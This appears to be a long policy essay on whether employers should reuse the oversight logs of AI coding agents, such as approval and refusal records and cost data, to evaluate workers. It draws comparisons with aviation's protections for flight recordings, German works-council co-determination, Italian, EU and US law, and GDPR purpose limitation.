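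Most of these errors are also in the measures calculated from the log, not in its entries on who opened which record. A measure of working time can be 40% too high even if every entry is correct. Hospitals keep the logs to expose improper access, and neither review examined whether reuse had made them better at this. The hospital evidence therefore shows that reuse can bring scrutiny, but not that the scrutiny improves oversight.

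### Does monitoring improve performance?

Besides accurate bills and research on workload, many employers expect monitoring to make people work better because they are being watched. In *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), Cornelius König, a psychologist at Saarland University, reviewed the research and concluded that monitoring has no overall effect on performance. It is associated with slightly more strain and slightly worse attitudes to the job. His review covers electronic monitoring in general, not the logs of AI agents.

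*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 separate samples. It found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01), and weak correlations with stress (0.11) and job satisfaction (−0.10). Performance targets and feedback seemed to worsen the effects on well-being, so leaderboards may do the same. König worked on both publications, but another researcher, Daniel Ravid of the University of New Mexico, also found no correlation with performance in a 2022 analysis of studies with more than 23,000 people.

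Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more behaviour that harms the employer, such as wasting its resources or working less than agreed, among monitored employees (a correlation of 0.09). Credal tells its customers that people tend to follow the rules on AI use better when they know that someone reviews the logs. It gives no evidence for this, and research on other kinds of monitoring weakly suggests the opposite.

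König points out that an average of zero can hide effects in both directions. *The Invisible Eye* reports a field study in which employees handled calls better when their assessments came closer together. Scientific American describes a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork. When top performers were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It did not fall when they were told that this was a reward for their good work. The software may have helped keep productivity up, but a short explanation from a manager seems to have worked just as well.

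Supporters of reuse can accept König's conclusion and still defend much of their case. A finance department can divide a bill correctly whether or not the engineers work any faster, and a cap limits spending even if nobody changes their habits. Workload research doesn't depend on changing how people work either. Lou and colleagues analysed operations that had already taken place, and their measure was useful because it couldn't have influenced how the anaesthetists worked.

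This reply covers only some kinds of reuse. To divide a bill among teams, a company needs each team's total and perhaps the names of a few very heavy users. To find out which tasks overload people, it needs patterns across many workers and can often leave out the names. A company that ranks its engineers to make them more productive relies on the effect that König looked for and did not find.

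## The case for keeping the logs for oversight alone

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's command, and it deletes a table of customer orders. The log shows that she took four seconds to accept. An investigator also needs to know what she thought the command would do and how many other agents were waiting for her answer. Only she can explain that, and she will probably say less if her manager uses the same log to write her appraisal.

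People who want to confine the logs to oversight argue that oversight depends on candour. It works better when people report errors nobody else has noticed, refuse doubtful actions and write down why they allowed others. An employer could use all of this against them. An engineer who reports her own bad approval has documented her mistake, and one who often refuses can look like the cause of a delay. If the log counts towards her rating, she is safer reporting less and approving more, and the company loses information it kept the log to obtain.

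*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that a log can be evidence when someone has to answer for an agent's action, but that accountability also needs people who can question the action and require a correction. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to challenge what an agent had done, though companies may have procedures they don't publish. They also cite work by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can itself make people fear surveillance and resist it.

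### Privacy and the purpose of the log

Workers often accept logging because they understand it to be for safety or security. Elastic, for example, presented its log to engineers as security telemetry. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, explains why reusing the logs can wrong workers even if it reveals no secret. She defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. She describes each flow by whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it passes.

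A patient may tell her doctor about her depression in confidence. If the doctor tells her employer, the doctor violates her privacy because the information has reached a different recipient on different terms. The same can happen with an engineer's commands and file paths. She expects the security team to receive them in order to catch attackers. If her manager receives the same entries in order to rank her, the recipient and the terms have changed. This matters even though the company already had the data. In FAU's scenario study, employees felt a greater invasion of privacy when managers could see the data, which fits this account.

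Nissenbaum favours existing norms by default, but she accepts that a new flow of information can override them if it serves the values of the setting better. A supporter of reuse could argue that research on overload passes this test. To rule out ranking, defenders of strict limits also need the argument from candour, that ranking harms the oversight for which people accepted the log.

The norms of a workplace are also debatable, because employers have always supervised work. *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) records a seminar at Bocconi University in March 2026 where labour lawyers discussed this. Elena Gramano pointed out that managerial control is a normal part of employment. Marta Otto considers it a privacy problem when it is no longer limited, transparent and clearly tied to a legitimate function of the job. She contrasts older supervision, which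 was occasional and visible, with digital monitoring, which runs continuously and is hard for workers to see. By her standard, quietly using a security log for appraisals is hard to defend, though openly using one to check a bill may be acceptable.

### Why the limits have to come first

Once a company keeps the log, each further use takes little effort. A manager who wanted to time engineers by hand would have to pay an observer, and the expense would make him consider whether the figures were worth having. With a log, he only needs to run a query. Finance may start by asking for team totals, then for the names of the heaviest users, and a department head may then ask for the same list before deciding on promotions. Each request looks like a small step from the last. Defenders of strict limits therefore want the company to set the rules before anyone has a use in mind, because a department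 that already depends on the figures will fight to keep them.

Aviation shows how a record can grow. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/2338* (2015), some older airliners could carry cockpit voice recorders that kept only the last 30 minutes of sound. Large aeroplanes first certificated from 2021 onwards must have recorders that keep 25 hours. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, explains in *Amendments* that the longer recording captures what crews do before and after even long flights. That helps investigators, but it also makes far more of a crew's conversation available to anyone who later finds another use for it. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, objects for this reason and asks in *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023) for recorders to keep only the current flight.

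### How aviation protects its records

Aviation is a good test of the strict view because it has restricted the use of its safety records for decades. These records are similar to agent logs but not identical. Airliners carry a voice recorder and a flight data recorder for use after accidents. Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights for patterns, such as unusually fast descents at one airport. Pilots and others can voluntarily report their own errors.

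ICAO's *Annex 13* (2016) requires the country investigating an accident to use cockpit recordings and witness statements only for accident investigation. A designated authority can allow another use only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this or future investigations. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) calls this the balancing test. For example, a court might want a recording as evidence, or a dead passenger's family might want to hear it. The authority may let the court use the recording, but countries must never release the audio to the public.

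ICAO's Annex 6 covers recordings from flights that didn't end in an accident. It limits the use of voice recordings to safety purposes, inspections of the recorder and criminal proceedings. ICAO added criminal proceedings for cases such as hijackings, where a crew member involved might refuse consent. Airlines may use flight data for maintenance and for safety analysis, under the protections of Annex 19.

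According to ICAO's *Safety Management Manual*, Annex 19 requires countries to ensure that nobody uses safety data in disciplinary proceedings against employees unless an exception applies. One exception covers facts that reasonably suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. Another covers data that a court needs, if the benefit outweighs the likely loss of future safety information. Under the manual, automatic recordings should receive the same respect as voluntary reports.

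Protection doesn't stop an employer from acting on a danger. The manual gives the example of an air traffic controller who reports that he briefly lost consciousness at work. No aircraft came too close to another, and his report is the only proof. His employer should take him off duty while doctors examine him and may have to retire him on medical grounds, but he shouldn't lose money or reputation as a result. ICAO expects that if the employer simply dismissed him, other controllers wouldn't report similar episodes.

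The main American rules restrict the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine airlines and pilots or take away their licences. Federal regulations bar it from using cockpit voice recordings to impose fines or act against licences. People send voluntary reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* rule, the FAA won't use those reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents or criminal offences.

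In 1995 the FAA began a voluntary trial in which airlines analysed data from routine flights. Airlines and pilots' associations supported it, but said they would not continue unless the FAA put protection from enforcement into its regulations. The FAA's proposal of July 2000 ruled out "punitive" enforcement but let the agency use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, saying this would destroy the programme. The FAA dropped the distinction in its final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), and promised not to use the data in any enforcement action except over criminal or deliberate acts. An employer who promises to use agent logs only for "coaching" makes a distinction much like the one the FAA proposed between punitive and remedial enforcement.

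| Record | Who may not use it, and for what | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording after an accident (ICAO) | Anyone, for purposes other than accident investigation | An authority finds that the benefit outweighs the harm to investigations |
| Voice recording in routine flights (EU) | The airline, for purposes other than safety or without the crew's consent | Checks that the recorder works |
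| Voice recording (US) | The FAA, for fines or action against licences | None in the clause itself |
| Flight data from an approved programme (US) | The FAA, for enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Voluntary report to NASA (US) | The FAA, for enforcement | Accidents and criminal offences |

The European rule is the closest parallel for an office worker because it binds the employer. To use a voice recording for safety, an airline must have a written procedure and the prior agreement of everyone concerned. The American rules in the table leave an airline free to discipline its own pilots, unless an agreement with them or another rule prevents it. ICAO concedes that national law might not cover relations between employer and employee, and suggests that countries use airline certification to require protection in those relations.

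### Did protection make people more open?

Regulators adopted these rules mainly to keep information coming. According to a note in Annex 13, people may stop speaking openly to investigators if others use investigation records for purposes unrelated to safety. Similarly, in 1983 the NTSB, which investigates accidents in the United States, recommended extending the voice recorder clause to operators not yet covered, because it believed more of them would then install recorders voluntarily. The FAA later extended the clause for that reason.

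These are predictions by experienced people, not measurements of what protection achieved. The evidence for the flight-data rule is slightly better. Twelve airlines, nearly all of them large, had programmes by the time the FAA issued it, and they and their pilots had said what they would do without protection. But they said it during a negotiation, when they had good reason to sound firm. And because the twelve programmes began before the final rule, they can't show that it led any airline to start one.

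In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept aviation staff's incident reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, has reported that its controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the first year after it. The increase is too large to dismiss as chance. But the law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so the figures don't separate the effect of protection from the effect of the new duty. They also don't show how many of the reports helped to prevent an accident.

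The evidence also applies more to some entries in an agent's log than to others. A controller can decide not to file a report, but an engineer can't stop Claude Code from recording what a model call cost. For automatic entries, protection matters mostly when someone has to explain them. European airline regulators have noticed this with flight data. *Good practice on the oversight of FDM programmes* (2015), from their working group on flight data monitoring, EAFDM, advises that talking directly to a crew in a trusting environment can yield more useful information than forcing them to write reports. The argument from candour is therefore weak for token counts and cost totals, but strong for incident reports and written reasons, and for approvals and refusals, which a worker can adjust to please a manager.

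### Does protection shelter misconduct?

One objection is that protecting the logs can hide bad behaviour. If a log shows that an engineer approved dozens of dangerous commands without reading them, a company that can't act on it leaves customers at risk and treats careful colleagues unfairly.

Aviation's exceptions address part of this. Deliberate and criminal acts lose protection, and under ICAO's rules so does gross negligence. Protection also covers only the record, so the FAA can still punish a violation that its own inspectors discover, and it expected to use the airlines' trend data to decide where to send them. A company could likewise discipline an engineer over a customer's complaint or a colleague's review of her code, even if it could not search her approval record for faults. It could also withdraw her access to dangerous tools until she completed more training, as long as the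 purpose was safety.

Each exception has a drawback, though. Under ICAO's rules, the protection lapses when facts give a reasonable basis for suspecting gross negligence, even without proof. An engineer who has just approved a destructive command can't know whether her employer will call it an honest mistake or gross negligence, so she may stay silent in the cases that matter most. IFALPA wants to remove this uncertainty by banning any use of onboard recordings outside accident investigation. That would make the promise clearer, but it would also protect a pilot whose recording showed a crime. ICAO's compromise is to settle in advance who decides whether an exception applies. Within a company, this could be the manager responsible for safety, or a panel that includes an employee representative.

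Someone who wants an agent log kept for oversight alone can still accept its use to dismiss a worker who stole data, since catching misuse is part of the log's original purpose. But they reject searching the log for slow workers, or for small mistakes to mention in an appraisal.

### Can an office copy aviation?

Critics also doubt that aviation's rules would work elsewhere. Airlines and pilots won protection from the FAA because they could refuse to take part in a voluntary programme that the agency wanted. Pilots also have unions, and a regulator can inspect an airline or withdraw its approval. Under the European guidance, airline management and crew representatives are expected to sign the confidentiality procedure, and crew representatives to help assess the data. Most office workers have no representatives to sign such a procedure, and they can't refuse the log because their employer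 can install it on their machines.

Even with these advantages, aviation's protection is incomplete. One basic requirement is that national law prevent the release of cockpit recordings to the public or for purposes other than investigation. Worldwide implementation of that requirement was 48.91%, according to *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020), a presentation by an ICAO safety officer. According to IFALPA's *Access to CVR Data for Maintenance Purposes* (2017), people have used voice recordings for purposes other than investigation even in countries that had fully adopted Annex 13.

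Defenders of strict limits reply that office workers have more power to withhold information than critics think. Workers can't stop the log, but they can say little after an incident, or do awkward work through a personal account, as Elastic feared. An employer that wants the full story therefore has its own reason to offer them protection. Defenders also argue that without unions or inspectors to check how a company uses the log, the rule should be simple, because workers can notice a breach of "no manager sees this" more easily than a breach of a long list of permitted uses.

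That reply is only partly convincing, because a company that makes such a promise on its own can withdraw it without anyone else's consent. Engineers would have to trust future managers to keep it, and may have no way to find out if they don't. Pilots' trust has a firmer basis. IFALPA asks for both an agreement with the pilots' association and legislation, so that neither an airline nor a government can change the terms by itself.

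Aviation's rules are strict, but they also give only limited support to a complete ban on reuse. European airlines may use flight data for other purposes if they remove the crew's identity, and they use it to improve pilot training. The FAA expected its programme to spread partly because it helped airlines contain costs. The rules mostly prevent records from being used against the people in them. A company that followed this example could study its agent log for wasteful tasks or confusing approval requests, but could not use it to rank its engineers. Deleting the engineers' names would not be enough. ICAO warns that a report about an aircraft type that only one airline flies can identify the airline, and sometimes the employee, even with every name removed.

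## The case for reuse on terms agreed with workers

In Europe, an airline that wants to use a cockpit voice recording to improve safety first needs the crew's agreement. Some people would give office workers a similar say over an AI agent's oversight log. They accept that an employer can have good reasons to reuse the log, but they want workers' representatives to know about the reuse, bargain over its terms and be able to enforce its limits. Under such a deal, the finance department might see what each team spends, but managers could not look at anyone's approval records.

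Many unions take this position. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB, calls for clear new rules on AI, including on *co-determination*, a legal right of workers' representatives to approve or block certain employer decisions. Negotiation appeals to unions partly because workers want some kinds of reuse themselves. A complete ban would also stop their representatives from using the log as evidence of overload.

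### Why individual consent is weak

An employer could instead ask each worker for permission. A manager might hand an engineer a form allowing him to use her log in appraisals. She may refuse, but he influences her pay and may be able to dismiss her. If she signs, nobody can tell whether she did so willingly or out of fear.

Halefom Abraha, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, examines this imbalance in *Navigating workers' data rights in the digital age* (2025), a working paper for the International Labour Organization. More than 162 countries have comprehensive data protection laws, he writes, but these often protect workers poorly, and some exclude them altogether. One weakness he lists is that the laws treat workers as consumers. A customer who dislikes an app's terms can delete the app, but an engineer usually can't refuse the logging without giving up the job.

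Consent would be a poor safeguard even if nobody were afraid to refuse, because usage analytics involve comparing people. If nine of ten engineers agree to share their figures and the manager knows the team's total, he can subtract to find the tenth engineer's figure, so her refusal protects her only if the rule covers the whole team.

An individual engineer is also unlikely to know what she is agreeing to. Few engineers would read the documentation closely enough to learn that Claude Code counts a dismissed approval request as a rejection. A representative who learns this once can use it when negotiating for all of them.

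### Germany's right to block

German employees can elect a works council, which represents them within the company and is separate from the trade unions. Where the law grants co-determination, a council that chooses to use this right can prevent the employer from proceeding without its agreement. If they fail to agree, either side can go to a conciliation board, whose decision binds both, as Brenscheidt (2026) explains in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for personnel directors.

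Section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical systems "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court asks whether a system is suited to monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the clause can cover a log that a company keeps to catch attackers, which a literal reading would leave out. In 2022 the court applied this test to Microsoft Office 365. Some employers' groups also accept the broad reading. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, states that the clause covers any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible.

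An oversight log like Claude Code's would almost certainly meet this test, because its events link an email address to the time and outcome of each decision. The works council would therefore have a say before the company switched on the log, not just when a manager first asked for a ranking. It could then set limits before any department depended on the figures, as defenders of strict limits also want.

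If a company ignores the works council, the council can ask a labour court to halt the rollout or suspend a system already in use, according to *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Covington. A court may also decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system. An employer that wants AI to help rate staff also needs the council's agreement on the principles of assessment.

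The first German court to consider the question in depth for an AI assistant ruled against the works council. A medical technology company wanted to give its staff access to ChatGPT through a web browser, according to Rödl's *AI systems in the employment relationship*. Its guidelines required employees to disclose when they had used AI to produce their work, but did not make them use it. The works council argued that the company should have involved it before issuing the guidelines. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court disagreed, finding that the guidelines neither regulated employees' general conduct nor involved monitoring, according to Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work*.

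The staff used private accounts, and the employer received no record of who had used ChatGPT, for how long or for what. Bird & Bird's legal commentary *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* therefore limits the lesson to employees who voluntarily use AI through private accounts. A company that runs an agent on its own accounts and keeps the log is in nearly the opposite position. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* describes a closer case, in which Microsoft's Copilot writes the minutes of a meeting and shows who said what, so others can trace each person's behaviour.

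The ruling also means that work done through personal accounts can fall outside both the company's log and the council's control. An employer could avoid negotiating by tolerating such accounts, but it would lose the record it needs to investigate an incident.

Employers complain mostly about delay. Negotiations over IT systems typically take months, and the two sides usually argue about data protection, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025). The law firm expects the Hesse Regional Labour Court's ruling that works councils have no right of co-determination over data protection as such to speed up these negotiations. Works councils still have the right to bargain over monitoring, but that right may change. Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work, and Covington expects employers' associations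 and unions to develop proposals that could include changes to the Act.

### What an agreement contains

The Thalia Theater in Hamburg has a works agreement for a Microsoft 365 pilot. It covers office software, not an agent's log, but it deals with similar questions about who may use data on people's work. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how a company might adapt the agreement's clauses to a coding agent.

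| Question | The theatre's agreement | Possible clause for an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| What may the employer use the data for? | An annex lists which personal data it may collect and for which purposes | Investigating incidents and reporting monthly costs by team |
| Who may see the data? | Another annex sets out roles and access rights | Security staff see events; finance sees totals |
| How long may it keep them? | Up to a maximum period, or less if the purpose ends sooner | Six months, or longer for an open investigation |
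| May it judge workers by them? | No, with exceptions | No rankings, appraisals or warnings, except for deliberate misconduct |

The theatre's ban on monitoring performance and behaviour, in the last row, does not apply where the clause on permitted purposes, or an older agreement on IT systems in general, allows such monitoring. An employee who read only the ban could think she had more protection than she does.

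Representatives would also want a minimum group size for reports drawn from an agent's log, because hiding names does little to conceal who is who in a small team. A rule against reports on fewer than ten people would help, though a manager could still compare reports on two overlapping groups and infer something about the people who are in only one of them. The agreement could prevent this by fixing the groups in advance.

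Representatives would also need a right to audit. If a company promises that no manager will open an approval record, the works council can check this only if the company records who searches the log. Some products already do part of this. Anthropic's smart reports, for example, record who reveals the hidden names, and an agreement could give the council the right to see that list.

Brenscheidt advises employers, but recommends much the same clauses. He tells them to settle the purpose of performance data, how long they keep it, who has access, and which conclusions about individuals they may not draw. He writes that this is often the works council's deepest concern and is usually negotiable without constraining legitimate operations. He also suggests requiring managers to write down why they accepted an AI system's performance rating unchanged.

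American unions have negotiated limits on how employers use comparable records. The national agreement between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union bars the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data, unless the driver has been dishonest. Under that wording, a supervisor could still notice a long stop in the GPS record, follow the driver the next day and base a dismissal on what he saw himself.

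German courts limit what an agreement with workers can guarantee. In a 2023 case, video from a factory gate suggested that a worker had left before a shift he was paid for. The Federal Labour Court held that a works agreement can't by itself prevent a court from considering such evidence. An engineer who deliberately stole data therefore couldn't count on a "no discipline" clause to keep the log out of court. The clause would be more useful against a manager who wanted to search the log for slow workers, because the works council could try to stop the search itself.

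A works agreement can't legitimise data processing that EU data protection law forbids, according to CMS's *EuGH*, a note on a ruling of the EU Court of Justice. The court acknowledged that employers and works councils know their workplaces well, but it wanted to prevent them from compromising on privacy to save money or make things simpler. A worker could still challenge an agreement in which the works council gave up too much protection.

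### Italy's agreement or permit

Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 also covers equipment that could allow remote monitoring of workers. An employer may install such equipment only for organisational or production needs, safety at work, or the protection of company property, and must first reach an agreement with union representatives. If they can't agree, or if the workplace has no representatives, the employer can ask the labour inspectorate for a permit. An Italian employer therefore needs outside approval even where workers have no representatives, whereas nobody can exercise the right to block a log in a German company without a works council.

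A 2015 reform in Italy exempted the tools that employees use to do their work. A coding agent is such a tool, but its log may not be. Elastic's developers could use their code editor without the script that records what its agent does, so a court might treat the script as separate monitoring equipment.

Italy's data protection authority made a similar distinction for email in 2024. It accepted that employers may need records of who wrote to whom, and when, to run an email service, but generally for no more than 21 days. It expects employers who keep them longer to follow the Article 4 procedure. By that reasoning, a company that stored an agent's log for many months would struggle to argue that the log was simply part of the tool.

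The 2015 reform also made secondary use easier. Once an employer has met the conditions of Article 4, it can use the data for any purpose connected with the employment relationship, including discipline, provided it has properly told workers how the tools work and how it carries out checks, and complies with data protection law. Union representatives who want to keep the log out of appraisals should therefore write that limit into the agreement, because Article 4 doesn't contain one.

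### Information and consultation in EU law

Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, but the Act gives workers no power to block the system. This duty, like the Act's logging duties, does not apply yet.

Software that evaluates the people using a coding agent may be high-risk under the Act, although the agent itself normally is not. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An engineer could therefore have a right to know about an AI system that rates her from the agent's log, even though the Act gives her no such right for the agent itself.

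This duty would not cover all reuse. A spreadsheet that divides refusals by approval requests is not an AI system, though it can damage an engineer's appraisal just as much. Smart reports may not count as high-risk when sold, because Anthropic says that companies should not use them to evaluate individuals. But under Article 25, an employer that changes a system's purpose and thereby makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than the duty to inform.

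The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, of whom there are about 43 million in the EU (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). It gives workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions and to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

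Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing automated monitoring or substantially changing it. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives. The platform can still go ahead if the representatives object, unless national law gives them more power.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging from *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Greece's parliament has also passed rules on platforms' use of AI, according to *Νέο νομοσχέδιο στη Βουλή για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στις πλατφόρμες εργασίας* (Madata.GR, 2026).

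The directive does not protect an engineer at a bank, even where it has become national law. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) want the EU to extend similar protection to conventional jobs. They cite an October survey of small and medium-sized companies in which 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. They argue that privacy law isn't enough because a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. They want employers to bargain over the introduction and design of such systems, since workers who hear about one shortly before it is installed have no real influence.

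The European Commission plans to address the subject in a Quality Jobs Act. According to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it named algorithmic management first among five areas for action, including protection from excessive monitoring, and consulted unions and employers until 28 September. Commission Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a July briefing for the European Parliament, Pape (2026) thought it still uncertain whether the Commission would propose new measures in all five areas.

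Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reports that the Commission had earlier answered Parliament's request for a law on algorithmic management by committing to a legislative act once the consultation ended. Workers would probably wait years for any new rights. The Platform Work Directive, for example, was due to become national law five years after the Commission proposed it in December 2021.

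### The United States

An American employer can usually reuse its logs without anyone's agreement. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of electronic communications, but it has exceptions for consent and for providers of the communications service. A company that runs an agent on its own systems and announces monitoring in its staff handbook will seldom break this law.

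Federal labour law offers more to workers who have a union. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, and it prohibits employers from spying on union activity. It also requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over those conditions. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that this duty extends to hidden surveillance cameras. A union could argue that it also extends to an agent's log that managers use to judge staff.

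But the union has no veto, because the employer can generally impose its final offer if both sides bargain in good faith and reach a deadlock. A German employer in the same position would have to persuade the conciliation board.

In a 2022 memo, the Board's general counsel proposed that the Board presume a violation when an employer's monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage workers from organising. This presumption could also have helped workers without a union. Her successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

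Connecticut, Delaware and New York require employers to tell workers about electronic monitoring, and New York employers must also have each new employee acknowledge the notice in writing or electronically. New York's fine is $500 for a first violation and at most $3,000 for later ones, which is trivial for a large company. The state exempts certain processes that don't target an individual and serve solely to maintain or protect a computer system. On that wording, an employer that relied on the exemption for a security log could lose it by using the same log to rank people, but it could continue the ranking if it gave notice.

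Employees have more rights in California, where the Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered the staff of larger companies since January 2023. These employers must tell workers what data they collect and why. Workers can ask to see their data, have it corrected and, with many exceptions, have it deleted. An engineer could ask to see her data to find out whether her employer had calculated a refusal rate for her.

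From January 2027, California employers must also give notice before they use automated technology to make significant decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. The rules apply when the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They probably wouldn't cover a manager who looks at a leaderboard and then makes his own decision. The rights are individual and don't oblige a company to negotiate over what it calculates.

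California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with a bill that would have restricted employers' use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes state legislatures as "scrambling" to deal with abuses of AI surveillance at work.

### Can representatives judge what they sign?

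Works council members may be nurses, accountants or machinists, and they have to negotiate about software that changes every few weeks. Brenscheidt describes three obstacles: few members have the technical knowledge to assess an AI system, members depend on what the employer chooses to disclose, and the employer may not know how the vendor's product works.

A clause can look harmless to someone who doesn't know how the log works. Suppose a council agrees that managers may see each engineer's refusal rate. Unless the agreement also specifies whether the rate includes automatic approvals, the employer can choose the calculation it prefers.

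German law helps by letting the works council bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021, the council hasn't had to prove that it needs one when it must assess AI. Arranging expert advice still takes time, and the product can change in the meantime.

Brenscheidt suggests that agreements should separate material changes, which require new negotiations, from minor updates, which require only notice and time for review. The two sides may disagree about which changes are material. For example, Anthropic stopped labelling some technical failures as rejections by the user, which looks like a minor correction but could have lowered an engineer's refusal count. It also allowed team leads to run smart reports. The reports needed no new data, but a council would have good reason to call this change material because team leads often write appraisals.

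According to Brenscheidt, there are no set templates for AI agreements, but councils now have examples to work from. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, is an annotated model agreement with suggested wording. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association, offers guidance for employers. The foundation linked to the German unions also publishes real agreements, and Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Einführung und Anwendung von Office 365* contains one from a publishing and printing company. A small council can borrow from these, though clauses written for email and shared documents won't cover approval records.

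Some evidence suggests that involving workers is beneficial. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved the quality of jobs. Brenscheidt cites a study by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, that associates works councils' involvement with greater acceptance of AI. But three firms are a small sample, and companies that involve their councils may already have better relations with staff. Neither result shows whether employers keep to agreed limits on how they use an agent's log.

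Representatives also have other interests to protect, and Brenscheidt notes that German works councils negotiate about AI alongside restructuring and job cuts. A council might accept individual rankings in return for fewer redundancies, and most employees might consider that a good deal. The engineer at the bottom of the ranking would suffer most of the harm. Because reuse that the majority accepts as legitimate can still be unfair to her, even supporters of bargaining have reason to want legal limits that no council can trade away.

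### Workers with nobody to bargain for them

In Germany, establishments with at least five employees can have a works council, but fewer than one in ten of them does, according to annual surveys by the country's Institute for Employment Research. Those with councils tend to be larger, but fewer than half of employees work in them. In the United States, about 10% of all employees and about 6% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

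Representation can be harder still when software lets a company manage people from a distance, because this can weaken their claim to a works council of their own. A delivery company in Germany directed its riders in some cities without any local management. Riders in several of these cities elected works councils, and the company challenged the elections. The Federal Labour Court sided with the company because its operations there were not independent enough to count as establishments, according to Buse's *BAG on platform work*.

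Supporters of agreed terms have two main proposals for workers without representatives. One is to require a public authority to approve monitoring in their place, as Italy does. The labour inspectorate can refuse a permit or attach conditions, but it knows less than a colleague would about which approvals take thought and which are routine. The other is to give everyone a minimum set of rights that bargaining can improve on. Aloisi and De Stefano call for a ban on intrusive surveillance, independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. Such rules could protect an engineer in a four-person company, provided she knew about them and dared to complain.

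German workers without a council can still elect one. According to Covington, a new council can claim co-determination over a monitoring system introduced before the council existed. The employer would then have to negotiate over a log it may have used for years, after its managers had grown used to the figures.

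## Does data protection law permit the reuse?

Workers with nobody to bargain for them still have individual rights over their data. In the EU, most of these come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. This includes an agent's log, because nearly every event has an email address or another identifier that the employer can match to a name. The GDPR allows employers to reuse such a log if they can justify the use. For example, a monthly cost total for each team is fairly easy to justify, but a ranking of individuals to decide pay is hard to justify.

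The closest decisions by courts and regulators concern warehouse scanners, email, web browsing and company cars, not the logs of AI agents.

### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Under the *purpose limitation* rule in Article 5(1)(b), a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The rule allows new purposes that are compatible with the original ones, so a company that switched on a log to catch attackers may sometimes use it for something else.

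Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible, when the company has neither the person's consent nor a law that authorises the new use:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which the company collected the data, particularly its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive, such as data on health or union membership
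- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

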